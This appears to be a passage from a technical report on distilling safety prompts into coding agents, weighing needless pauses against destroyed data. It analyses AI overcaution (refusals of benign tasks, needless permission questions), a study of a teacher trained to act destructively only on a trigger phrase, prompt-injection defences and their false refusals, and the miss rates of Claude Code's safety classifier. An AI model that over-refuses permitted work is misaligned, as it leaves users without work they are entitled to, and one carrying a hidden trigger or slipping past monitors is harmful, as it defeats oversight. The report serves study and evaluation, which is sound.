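A cautious teacher doesn't always produce a cautious student. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes a chat teacher steered so strongly towards refusal that it rejected nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, while its student showed no over-refusal. However, the researchers detected the student's refusals by searching for typical phrases, which can't show whether it left a task unfinished. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) is closer in method because it distils safety system prompts, but these are single paragraphs for chat models.

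Chat results, including a low refusal rate, are also a weak basis for predicting how an agent will behave at a shell prompt. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports that five models, tested on 2,304 prompts, often refused an unsafe request in text but still made the tool call. In some cases they did this for 66% of the requests they had refused in chat.

### Rules without their exceptions

Rule 2 of the sample prompt requires the agent to ask before deleting anything, with three exceptions. The teacher has the whole rule in its context at every step, while the student is trained only on what the teacher did. In the disk-cleaning task, a teacher that follows the rule deletes `build/` without asking but asks about `results_old/`, because a project command regenerates only `build/`. The student has to infer that reason from examples.

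Suppose the teacher pauses before 5% of the deletions that an exception covers and before 95% of the others, and that exceptions cover 30% of the deletions in the distillation set. If the student can't tell the two kinds apart, its loss is lowest when it pauses at the average rate for both:

0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.68

The teacher pauses on 5% of the deletions covered by an exception, where a pause is needless, and on 95% of the rest, where it is needed. A student that learns none of this distinction pauses on 68% of both, so it is more annoying than its teacher and also less safe. A real student will learn some of the distinction, and its rates will fall between these figures and the teacher's.

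Dang and colleagues found tentative evidence that conditional habits are harder to pass on than general ones. They trained a teacher to take destructive actions only when a trigger phrase was present. Across three training runs, it chose a destructive action first in 18% to 64% of trials with the phrase and in 6% to 12% without it. Its students, trained on filtered harmless trajectories, showed none of this difference. They caution that this teacher's habit was weaker to begin with, which may explain the result.

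A model can pick up a general habit from training data that shows no sign of it. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios. One version learned to avoid harm to people at the expense of its assigned goal, and the other learned to accept such harm. They then trained smaller models from other families on the correct answers each version gave to ordinary science and reasoning questions. This data contained no harmful requests or refusals, but the models trained on the harm-avoiding version's answers became more likely to avoid harm in management dilemmas. They also became less likely to pursue their goal in control cases where only property was at stake.

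The shift towards caution was larger in the students than in the teacher.

| | Harm avoided, ordinary version | Harm avoided, harm-avoiding version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, Qwen3-32B | 50.6% | 56.3% | +5.7 points |
| Student, Qwen2.5-7B | 45.6% | 58.7% | +13.2 points |
| Student, Granite-4.1-8B | 44.7% | 51.5% | +6.9 points |

For the students, the "ordinary version" is the same model distilled from the unmodified teacher. These figures come closest to published evidence that distillation can amplify caution, but they cover only one teacher and two students. Transfer from a second teacher, Mistral-Small, was weaker and less consistent. Distillation also does not amplify every habit, since the students of the harm-accepting teacher shifted less than that teacher had.

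Part of the extra caution may come from something other than the harm-avoiding teacher. In one variant, another model paraphrased the teachers' answers before Granite learned from them. Granite's willingness to act in the property-only cases fell by 14 percentage points after training on the harm-avoiding teacher's answers and by 7 points after training on the unmodified teacher's.

A tester can detect lost exceptions by comparing the student with the teacher on each rule. On rule 3, which has no exceptions, the two should behave alike. On rules 1, 2, 5 and 6, the student will pause more often than the teacher where an exception applies, and possibly less often where none does. Its explanations may also state a rule without its exception, such as "I need permission before deleting files". To confirm this, the tester can add only the missing exception to the request, such as "Files that a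 project command regenerates can be deleted without asking." If the pauses stop, the student had learned the rule without its exception.

*Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) suggests a partial safeguard. Its training method removes a long policy from the agent's input but keeps a short identifier to indicate which policy applies. For an operational-safety prompt, the identifier would take a few tokens instead of thousands, but the student would still have to learn the exceptions from the training examples.

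### Too many dangerous tasks

Developers tend to build distillation sets from tasks where the safety rules apply, since a model can't learn how to handle deletion from a task with nothing to delete. The sets therefore contain many tasks involving production databases and uncommitted notebooks, while most real deletions involve caches and compiled code.

The imbalance matters most when the agent is unsure. Suppose half of the deletions in the distillation set are dangerous, but only one in fifty is dangerous in real use. The student relies on a clue (such as a folder that Git does not track) that appears in 80% of dangerous cases and 20% of harmless ones. The teacher investigates further and pauses only when the deletion is dangerous.

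| | Distillation set | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions that are dangerous | 50% | 2% |
| Dangerous, among those with the clue | 80% | 7.5% |
| Student's pause rate when it sees the clue | 80% | 80% |
| Needless pauses for each needed one | 0.25 | About 12 |

A student that pauses at 80% of untracked folders matches how often its teacher pauses there in training, but in real use it asks a dozen needless questions for each useful one. It has learned its training data correctly, but that data doesn't represent the work it will do. Meta had a similar problem with false refusals in Llama 2's chat model, which is relevant to how developers should choose trajectories and mix in ordinary tasks.

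Further training may not remove this added caution. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes four models trained first for safety and then for helpfulness in ToolEmu, the simulated tool environment that Bonagiri and colleagues also used. The models kept 84% of their safety gains after the second stage. This is welcome if they learned good judgement in the first stage, but some of any needless pausing they learned there could persist too, though the safety scores do not measure that directly.

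When this mechanism is at work, the student pauses about as often as its teacher on new tasks built like those in the distillation set, but more often than its teacher on tasks sampled from real sessions. Lost exceptions usually cause a visible gap between student and teacher on both sets. The tester should therefore run both models on some tasks that nobody selected for danger.

### Reacting to words

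A student may learn to associate certain words with pausing. If the teacher paused in most trajectories that mention "delete" or "prod", the words alone predict its behaviour fairly well, and the student can lower its loss without checking what the command does. It will then hesitate over `prod_colors.css`, a harmless style sheet, but overwrite an uncommitted notebook without pausing when it uses `mv`, which moves files and usually replaces an existing file without warning.

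The most detailed study of this kind of failure in agents is *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026), which concerns a different danger. It tested models trained with three defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or file for the agent to read. StruQ fine-tunes a model on text with markers that separate instructions from data. SecAlign trains a model to prefer the response in each pair that ignores the attack. Meta SecAlign is Meta's own version of SecAlign.

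Li and Zhao ran these models on 97 benign tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that covers office work, banking, travel and messaging. The first-step figures describe the agent's behaviour before it had read any tool output.

| Model and defence | Valid first step | Refused | Unusable output | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, none | 96.9% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, StruQ | 22.7% | 8.2% | 69.1% | 80.4% |
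| Llama-3-8B, SecAlign | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0.0% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B, none | 97.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 50.5% |
| Mistral-7B, StruQ | 23.7% | 5.2% | 71.1% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B, SecAlign | 53.6% | 46.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The defenses StruQ and SecAlign caused the agent to fail at the first step in 46% to 77% of tasks, compared with 2% to 3% for the undefended models. When a user asked for the quarterly report in the documents folder, Llama with SecAlign replied that it could not access files, although its instructions listed the file tools. It repeated this answer until it ran out of steps.

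Only some of these failures are over-caution. SecAlign's failures are refusals, but StruQ's are mostly malformed commands, which look more like general damage from fine-tuning. To check whether StruQ's markers had caused the harness to misread valid commands, Li and Zhao stripped the markers before parsing each command and inspected the remaining failures by hand. They concluded that most were genuine.

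Llama with StruQ took a valid first step in only 22.7% of tasks but reportedly completed 80.4%. Retries explain part of this gap, because the harness prompts the model to try another approach after a failed step and continues for up to ten steps. The agent made 22 valid first steps and completed 78 tasks, so it must have completed at least 56 tasks after an invalid first step.

The other part is probably that completions were counted loosely. Li and Zhao define a completed task as one that ends with a correct result, but completions and timeouts add up to 100% for every model, so no runs are reported as ending with a wrong answer. StruQ's runs include 40 tasks that ended within two steps, although only 22 began with a valid step. If retries count as steps, as the paper describes, the agent must have declared at least 18 tasks finished without a successful tool call. The completion rates probably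 include wrong answers, even for the undefended models.

There are other reasons to treat the figures as rough. The reported run lengths imply an average of at most 6.5 steps for Llama with SecAlign, but the paper gives 7.78. Li and Zhao also added attack-like phrases to about 30% of tool outputs, so failures after the first step may partly be reactions to those phrases. The models are small and older than those developers now use as agents. The losses may differ in size for a current model or for training against destructive actions.

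The Meta SecAlign result is the most useful one for developers because it suggests that defensive training need not make an agent much worse. Its completion rate was only 1.0 percentage point below that of undefended Llama-3-8B. The comparison is imperfect because Meta SecAlign starts from Llama-3.1-8B, which Li and Zhao did not run undefended on these tasks. Meta SecAlign never refused a first step, while SecAlign, which also uses preference training, refused almost half, so the details of the data and training evidently matter a great deal.

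Li and Zhao argue that the models learned to recognize surface patterns instead of real threats. Their best evidence comes from 61 harmless technical passages containing words such as "ignore", "override" and "bypass". StruQ's Llama model refused about 70% of them regardless of subject. SecAlign's model refused 3% of those on general topics and 45% of those that also used security terms. For example, it would help override a timeout setting but not bypass certificate checks in a test environment. The contrast between general and security-related passages is more informative than the overall rates, which exaggerate the problem because the researchers chose passages that undefended models answered and defended ones tended to refuse.

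Warning language may not fully explain the added caution. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) examines how agents respond to fabricated warnings that give them a false reason to hold back. More cautious agents could be more susceptible to these warnings, even when their performance on clean tasks had not changed. Explicit warning language appeared to contribute, but its effect varied between models and tasks. Results on publishing tasks suggest that agents also responded to the likely consequences of the action.

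To separate words from consequences, a tester can vary them independently.

| | Neutral name | Alarming name |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless action** | Delete `build/`, which a command rebuilds | Delete `prod-build/`, which the same command rebuilds |
| **Dangerous action** | Overwrite the uncommitted `analysis.ipynb` | Overwrite the uncommitted `prod-analysis.ipynb` |

An agent is reacting to the name if it pauses mainly in the right-hand column, and judging the action if it pauses mainly in the bottom row. The project must make clear that `prod-build/` is only a local folder, since otherwise a pause there could be reasonable. It also helps to add an outdated warning to a project file, because tests on projects without such warnings can miss this kind of over-caution.

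### When the prompt comes back

A distilled student may still encounter its old rules, or similar ones, after training. Someone may leave the prompt in the harness, a project may contain a file with similar rules, or a developer may add new warnings after an accident, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

The training loss is computed only on the student without the prompt, so it does not constrain how the student behaves with the prompt. Adding the prompt may have no effect, or it may push the student further in the direction training has already moved it.

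In the invented four-condition table, the prompt raises the original model's needless-pause rate from 4% to 12%, which multiplies the odds of a needless pause by about 3.3. The student needlessly pauses in 22% of runs without the prompt. Adding the prompt would raise that rate to 48% if it had the same effect on the odds, and would leave it at 22% if it had no effect. The table's rate with the prompt is 32%, so the student would have already absorbed some of the prompt's influence, but not all of it.

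In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how a distilled student behaves when it is given its prompt again. They used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher corrects it token by token. Their 14 configurations combined six models with medical questions, classification of harmful posts, two puzzle games and mathematics. The prompts contained general instructions, game advice or problem-solving tips.

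In each configuration, the evaluation counted the cases that the student got right without the prompt but wrong with the prompt restored.

| Tasks | Configurations | Correct results spoiled by the prompt | Configurations in which overall accuracy fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 4 | 3.7% to 15.7% | 2 |
| Harmful-post classification | 4 | 4.8% to 7.5% | 3 |
| Puzzle games | 4 | 5.6% to 41.2% | 3 |
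| Mathematics | 2 | 7.1% and 15.9% | 1 |

Restoring the prompt made between 3.7% and 41.2% of correct results wrong. It also corrected some wrong results, so overall accuracy fell in nine configurations and rose in five. In the worst case, a model that had learned to cross a grid without falling into holes won 63.8% of games without its instructions and 52.6% with them.

Some of these reversals would have happened anyway. In the games and mathematics, the model chose its words partly at random, so running the same condition twice would also turn some successes into failures. For example, the smaller mathematics model apparently lost 15.9% of its correct answers because of the prompt, yet its overall accuracy changed by only 0.1 points. The lower figures from the medical and classification tests are more reliable because those tests did not involve this randomness. Each configuration used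 a single training run.

None of the tasks measured caution. In the classification task, models judged posts, so their errors were wrong judgements rather than refusals. The experiment therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that a distilled student can perform worse when its own prompt is restored. Whether restoring a safety prompt causes more needless pauses remains untested.

Wang and colleagues also tried a remedy they call No-Context Anchoring, which adds a second term to the loss that penalises the student for behaving differently with the prompt than without it. The share of spoiled results fell in 12 of the 14 configurations, and by an average of 7.2 percentage points across all 14. The remedy did worst where the prompt was still useful, and one small model's win rate with instructions dropped from 86.5% to 70.1%. Agent developers face the same risk, because a student trained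 to ignore its safety prompt might not become more careful when an operator deliberately restores it.

Needless pauses caused by the prompt itself are the easiest to recognise. They become less frequent when the tester removes the prompt, and copies of the same model behave differently in different harnesses. Safety rules can also appear in project files and tool descriptions, so the tester should search the whole input before concluding that the prompt is absent.

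### How small pause rates add up

Whatever the cause, a small tendency to pause becomes a large problem over a long task. If the probability of a needless pause at each step is p, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 2% chance per step, a 40-step task has a 1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55% chance of containing at least one needless pause.

| Chance per step | 10 steps | 40 steps | 200 steps |
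|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 55% | 98% |

Suppose a teacher pauses needlessly at 0.5% of steps and its student at 2%. The difference is only 1.5 percentage points on a test that scores single steps, but over tasks of 40 steps, the student would needlessly interrupt about three times as many tasks as the teacher. To keep the share of interrupted tasks below 5%, the student could pause needlessly at no more than about 0.13% of steps.

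The damage from a pause depends on whether a user answers it. If a user answers promptly and the agent continues, a 2% chance of pausing at each step means an average of 0.8 interruptions per 40-step task. If nobody answers and each pause ends the run, only 45% of tasks get through without stopping.

These figures are only a guide because real steps are not independent, and needless pauses may be concentrated in certain tasks. If one task in ten has a 20% chance of a pause at every step and the rest have none, the average is still 2% per step, but only about 10% of 40-step tasks contain a pause, and those average eight pauses each. The developer would see a few unusable sessions instead of occasional interruptions in most sessions, and would need to find out what the unusable ones have in common.

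The results for Llama with SecAlign suggest this kind of clustering. It refused 47.4% of first steps, and 36.1% of its tasks ran out of steps, against 13.4% for the undefended model. If each retry had independently carried the same chance of refusal, fewer than one task in a thousand would have had ten refusals in a row. Some of the runs that ran out of steps failed for other reasons, but Li and Zhao describe agents repeating almost the same refusal until the end. They had set the models to always choose the most probable next token, which makes such repetition more likely.

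An agent that pauses once may also become more likely to pause again. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which models saw examples of refusals before receiving a legitimate agent task. After 20 examples, the rate of wrongful refusals rose from 0% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.6% to 12.8% for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. Qwen3-30B-A3B barely changed, reaching 0.8%. If an agent's own pauses have a similar effect, a needless question early in a task would lead to more of them later, which would raise the total number of needless questions but not the number of tasks with at least one.

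The pause rate may also change as the session grows. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports that agents' refusal rates shifted unpredictably with input length and rose significantly in some models with enough padding. A student can also drift into situations that its teacher's trajectories never covered, a mismatch that on-policy distillation tries to reduce. A pause rate measured over the first ten steps may therefore poorly predict the rate at step 150. Developers can check this by running some tasks at full length and recording the step at which each pause occurs.

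## Weighing interruptions against destroyed data

An agent that asks more questions usually destroys fewer files, up to a point. A developer therefore has to decide how many interruptions and unfinished tasks to accept to avoid one loss. They should record these numbers before filtering any training data, because someone who has already seen the candidate models can always choose numbers that favour the one they like.

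### When one question pays for itself

Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder. Let p be the chance that the deletion would destroy something the user wants to keep, and L the loss if it does. Let c be the loss from interrupting the user, and d the chance that the user, when asked, notices the danger and says no. L and c must be in the same unit, here minutes of the user's time.

- Expected cost of acting without asking: p × L
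- Expected cost of asking first: c + p × L × (1 − d)

Asking is cheaper when

p × L × d > c

Suppose a mistake would destroy 1,200 minutes (20 hours) of work and a question would interrupt the user for 3 minutes. If the user catches every mistake (d = 1), the question is worthwhile once p exceeds 3 / 1,200, or 0.25%. If the user catches only 13.6%, the threshold rises to 3 / (1,200 × 0.136), or about 1.8%.

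At both thresholds, the developer is interrupted 400 times for each loss prevented, because 400 interruptions of 3 minutes do as much harm as the loss. That ratio stays the same when the user is inattentive, but it takes more questions to prevent one loss at any given level of risk, so the agent has to ask only about riskier actions.

The formula is a simple case of the value of information from decision theory. *Value of Information* (2026) applies the general version to agents. The agent compares the results it expects from acting now and from acting after hearing an answer, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that an answer has no informational value if it doesn't change the agent's beliefs, its authority, or the value of its options. When an agent asks for permission it already has, the answer usually changes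 none of these.

The threshold depends heavily on what the agent might destroy. The losses below are invented, and each interruption costs 3 minutes.

| What the agent might destroy | Loss in minutes | Threshold if the user catches everything | Threshold if the user catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cache that refills by itself | 10 | 30% | Asking never pays |
| This morning's notebook | 240 | 1.25% | 9.2% |
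| Several days of work | 1,200 | 0.25% | 1.8% |
| A production database | 60,000 | 0.005% | 0.04% |

An agent trained to ask above one fixed probability would ask too much about caches or too little about databases.

The formula compares asking only with acting at once, but an agent can often do better by investigating first, as the teacher did. In the earlier example of a student that pauses at untracked folders, 7.5% of those folders were dangerous to delete in real use. That is far above the 1.8% threshold for a possible loss of 1,200 minutes, so asking is better than deleting blindly. A developer should still estimate p after the checks that a competent operator would have made, because an earlier estimate can justify questions that one command could have answered.

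Agents may also be bad at applying such a rule. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) compared a value-of-information threshold with a simple limit on questions per session. At equal expected cost, agents with the limit earned 3.0 to 4.2 more points of reward. The formula may work better as a way for developers to weigh pauses than as an instruction to the agent.

### How often people catch the mistake

The figure of 13.6% comes from a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It used to show users a permission prompt before running commands or changing files. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that most of its paid plans would switch to auto mode by default. In this mode a second model, the classifier, reviews actions that could do harm and blocks those it judges too dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives as one reason for the change that users approve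 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. If only one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. But an approval doesn't prove that the user wanted the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving.

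Anthropic's experiment tests attention more directly. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%).

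Testers also became less attentive during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. For a loss of 1,200 minutes, that decline raises the asking threshold from about 1.5% to 5%.

Anthropic was using these figures to justify a product change, and none of the testers' own files were at risk. In his post on the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation requests wear people out, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions.

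For a developer distilling an agent, the bigger problem is that routine permission prompts differ from questions the agent chooses to ask. The harness shows permission prompts automatically, mostly for safe commands. An agent's question can be rare, explain the risk and name the file in doubt, so a user may read it more carefully. In Anthropic's data, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of permission requests. That gap may partly reflect closer reading, but many of the plans may also have been poor. Agents' questions are common enough to matter, since Claude Code stops to ask during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

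*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives a much higher value of d. People without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions. When the agent proposed to permanently delete an old work timesheet, 22 of the 34 refused. With d at 0.596, the threshold for a loss of 1,200 minutes is about 0.42%.

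Yan's participants had reason to be alert, because more than a third of the requests were unwanted and each came with a plain description. Real agents propose harmful actions far less often. Participants who first wrote their own rules, which mostly told the agent to ask, refused only 66 of the 199 unwanted actions that later reached them. The groups are not strictly comparable, partly because the rules had already removed some actions, but the difference suggests that d varies a lot with the interface.

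The experiment also gives two reasons to adjust the estimate of time lost to each interruption. Participants who approved each action spent about 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or 8 seconds per prompt. A developer who counted only those seconds would set the threshold more than 20 times lower than one who used 3 minutes. The 3-minute figure allows for the time people need to return to other work, a delay for which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites older research on badly timed interruptions. The same participants also refused about 6% of the actions their task required. If each mistaken refusal wastes 20 minutes, this adds about 1.2 minutes to the average time lost per question about a harmless action.

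Reasonable bounds on d for a first calculation are 0.136 and 0.6. A developer can then measure d by inserting a few harmless imitations of destructive requests, worded like the agent's own questions, into the sessions of consenting testers.

An automatic check in the harness makes it less worthwhile for the agent to ask the user. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers had blocked only six of these. If an action has a 2% chance of being destructive and a check with an 89% catch rate lets it through, the remaining chance is about 0.2%. With d set to the testers' rate of 6/116, or about 5%, asking would be worthwhile only if that chance were nearly 5%, so at 0.2% the harm from interrupting would far outweigh the expected benefit.

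### From one action to a whole model

A distilled model makes thousands of these decisions, and the developer sees only the totals. The invented figures below are for 1,000 permitted tasks. The developer removed needlessly cautious trajectories from the distillation set before training the filtered model on it.

| | Original model | Unfiltered distillation | Filtered distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
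| Destructive actions | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| Completions | 850 | 760 | 835 |

Unfiltered distillation results in 10 fewer destructive actions and 90 fewer completions than the original, an average of 9 lost completions for each destructive action avoided. Filtered distillation results in 9 fewer destructive actions and 15 fewer completions, an average of about 1.7 lost completions for each destructive action avoided.

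A developer who would accept 20 lost completions for each destructive action avoided has reason to prefer the filtered model to the unfiltered one. Moving from the filtered model to the unfiltered one avoids only one more destructive action and loses another 75 completions, far more than the developer would accept. Both models are within the developer's limit on average, but the unfiltered model's average of 9 hides this difference.

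To compare all three models at once, the developer can choose an exchange rate k and calculate

score = completions − k × destructive actions

| Exchange rate k | Original model | Unfiltered distillation | Filtered distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **838** | 758 | 832 |
| 30 | 490 | 700 | **745** |
| 100 | −350 | **560** | 535 |

The filtered model is the best choice for any exchange rate k between about 1.7 and 75, so the developer only needs enough confidence that k lies in that range.

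The losses already estimated give a value for k. If the user loses 1,200 minutes on average to a destructive action and saves 40 minutes from a completed task, k is 1,200 / 40, or 30. The 40 minutes should be the time the agent actually saves. If the user has to check the result, that may be much less than the time the task would take by hand.

This calculation leaves out needless questions in tasks that the agent still finishes. If the unfiltered model asks 300 of them per 1,000 tasks and the filtered model asks 100, the extra 200 questions take 600 minutes at 3 minutes each, equivalent to losing 15 completions. Avoiding the last destructive action then means giving up the equivalent of 90 completions instead of 75.

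The difference between two and three destructive actions in 1,000 tasks could also easily be due to chance. If the true difference is zero, the developer loses those 75 completions without preventing any destructive actions, so a high marginal rate is justified only after tests on trap tasks have confirmed the benefit.

### What a single rate hides

An average loss of 1,200 minutes may combine many small accidents with one disaster. The filtered model completes 75 more tasks than the unfiltered one, which saves 3,000 minutes at 40 minutes per task, but it also takes one more destructive action. The filtered model is clearly better if that action deletes a notebook containing a morning's work, but worse if it deletes a production database that represents 60,000 minutes of work. The developer therefore needs to record what each destructive action destroyed as well as how many there were.

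Anthropic graded real Claude Code sessions on a severity scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and company-wide, irreversible harm scores 10. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the grading was done by another model. Counting only harms above a stated severity is still worth copying.

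In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Where the chance of recovery was known, 40% of the harm was permanent, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% was easy to undo. Public reports probably overrepresent dramatic losses, and some of these reports concern leaked passwords rather than deleted files. Even so, the harm varied so much in how hard it was to repair that an average loss would be misleading.

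The same action can also be permanent on one computer and easy to undo on another. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. If restoring a folder takes 5 minutes instead of 1,200, a 3-minute question is worthwhile only when the chance of an unwanted deletion exceeds 60%, even if the user is perfectly attentive. Caution that suits a laptop without backups is therefore excessive in an environment with snapshots. Such a file system doesn't protect a remote database, so the developer still needs to weight those losses separately.

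Asking a question wastes more time in unattended runs. Suppose a user starts an eight-hour job in the evening and the agent asks a question after one hour. Nobody answers, so the action can't do any harm and d is effectively 1. If the seven lost hours count as 420 minutes of the user's time, asking is worthwhile only when the chance of a 1,200-minute loss exceeds 35%. This assumes the agent does nothing else while it waits.

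Harnesses have the same difficulty. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, it normally tells the agent to find a safer route. After three consecutive blocks, or 20 in a session, the harness asks the user what to do. If the agent is running without an interface, the harness ends the process because there is nobody to ask. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that approval requests often make long background sessions impossible.

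Users who tire of an agent's questions may turn off its safeguards altogether. Trębacz and colleagues describe Codex users who switch to full-access mode or write rules that approve every command beginning with `python`. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Neither source shows how many people would have kept the safeguards if the agent had asked fewer questions, but even a small effect could cancel the benefit of a more cautious model.

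In the invented example, the unfiltered model destroys something in 2 of 1,000 tasks and the filtered model in 3. Suppose a share x of the unfiltered model's users become so annoyed that they return to the original model, with its 12 destructive actions per 1,000 tasks. The two options are equally destructive when

2(1 − x) + 12x = 3, so x = 10%

If more than one user in ten goes back to the less cautious model, releasing the more cautious one leads to more destroyed data. Tests that assign a fixed model to each task can't detect this, so the developer also needs to track which models and permission modes people use after release.

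Users may also differ in how many interruptions they would accept to avoid losing data. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained only 2.1%. Each customer can edit a prompt to reflect such preferences, whereas distillation builds the same tradeoff into the model for everyone.

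Developers agreed more about when an agent should stop. In the survey, 65% wanted it to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to do so when instructions were ambiguous. But they might not consider each request carefully, since 64% of the same developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review.

### A rate or a ceiling

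An exchange rate permits any harm if the model completes enough additional tasks. With k at 30, a model that destroys one more production database per 1,000 tasks scores higher if it also completes at least 31 more of those tasks. Many people would find this unacceptable and would prefer a fixed limit on severe harm, regardless of how many more tasks the model completes.

A developer can correct the rate if someone can estimate the loss. A database worth 60,000 minutes calls for a k of 1,500, not 30. For the worst accidents, though, the estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and the decision depends on it. To set a ceiling, the developer only has to decide which harms are severe and how often they may happen. A ceiling also protects people who get nothing from the trade, such as customers whose records disappear so that someone else's agent can finish more jobs.

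*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) combines the two ideas in a rule for single actions. Let R be the expected loss from going ahead, κ the cost of abstaining, δ a limit on loss and ε a limit on probability. The agent may proceed only if

R ≤ min(δ, κ) and Pr(loss > δ) ≤ ε

Suppose abstaining loses 3 minutes, the threshold for a severe loss (δ) is 60 minutes, and the highest allowed probability of a severe loss (ε) is 1 in 100,000. Deleting a cache passes if it has a 25% chance of losing 12 minutes, because the expected loss is 3 minutes and the possible loss is below δ. A database command with a 1 in 20,000 chance of losing 60,000 minutes has the same expected loss, but it fails because its probability of a severe loss is five times ε.

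Some products already have a ceiling of zero for certain actions. Claude Code's classifier is meant never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. Users who want to send them have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Rule 3 of the sample prompt sets the same ceiling for force-pushing.

A ceiling of zero dangerous actions is easy to state for one recognisable command, but for a broad category it can mean interrupting almost all safe work. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) tested an automatic guard on 125 actions, many of them ambiguous or disguised. To let no dangerous action through, the guard had to send about 100% of the safe ones to a human as well. Turan also tried an exchange rate between errors, with a penalty of 1 for a false alarm, 5 for missing an action that needed approval and 50 for missing one that should have been blocked.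 The policy with the lowest penalty was still to ask about nearly everything, though Turan acknowledges that the chosen penalties drive this result. The actions were also unusually hard to classify, so the figures don't apply to routine work, but they show that neither a ceiling nor an exchange rate can make up for an inability to tell safe actions from dangerous ones.

Asking about every action may not meet the ceiling, because people get tired. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then becomes steadily less so. In the simulation, 42% of dangerous actions got through when the guard escalated 64% of all actions, and 57% got through when it escalated every action. Turan assumed the decline in reliability, though Anthropic's testers showed a similar pattern.

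How much fatigue matters depends on how common the dangers are. The testers' block rate fell by 12 percentage points over about 50 prompts, or 0.24 points per prompt. If a danger that could cause a 1,200-minute loss is certain to come up later in the session, each needless question adds about 2.9 minutes of expected loss to the 3 minutes it already takes. The added loss falls to less than two seconds if only one session in a hundred contains such a danger.

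Ceilings are also hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that an agent causes at most one severe loss in 100,000 tasks, a developer would need about 300,000 independent runs without one. An exchange rate depends on the same unknown frequency, but an error in estimating it changes the score gradually, while under a ceiling the same error can turn a pass into a failure. A ceiling also implies an exchange rate, even if nobody states it. In the invented example, allowing at most two destructive actions per 1,000 tasks would force the developer to choose the unfiltered model and give up 75 completions to avoid one more destructive action. Allowing three would make the filtered model acceptable but give no credit for improving it further.

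The best approach is probably to set a limit on each of a few severe harms and weigh everything else against completed tasks at set rates. If a completed task counts as 40 minutes, a developer might use values like these.

| Harm | Example | Limit or price |
|---|---|---|
| Repair takes about an hour | Overwriting a file that has an old backup | 1.5 completions |
| Days of work lost | Deleting uncommitted code | 30 completions |
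| Severe or affecting other people | Emptying a production table | At most 1 in 100,000 tasks |

The developer first rejects any model known to exceed the limit, then ranks the others by their scores. The weights used in the scores can also guide which trajectories to keep in the distillation set. Because no practical test can confirm that a model stays within a limit of 1 in 100,000, the developer should enforce the limit outside the model where possible. For example, an agent without the password to the production database can't empty its tables, however the agent was trained, and it doesn't have to interrupt anyone to stay within the limit.

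## Choosing which trajectories to train on

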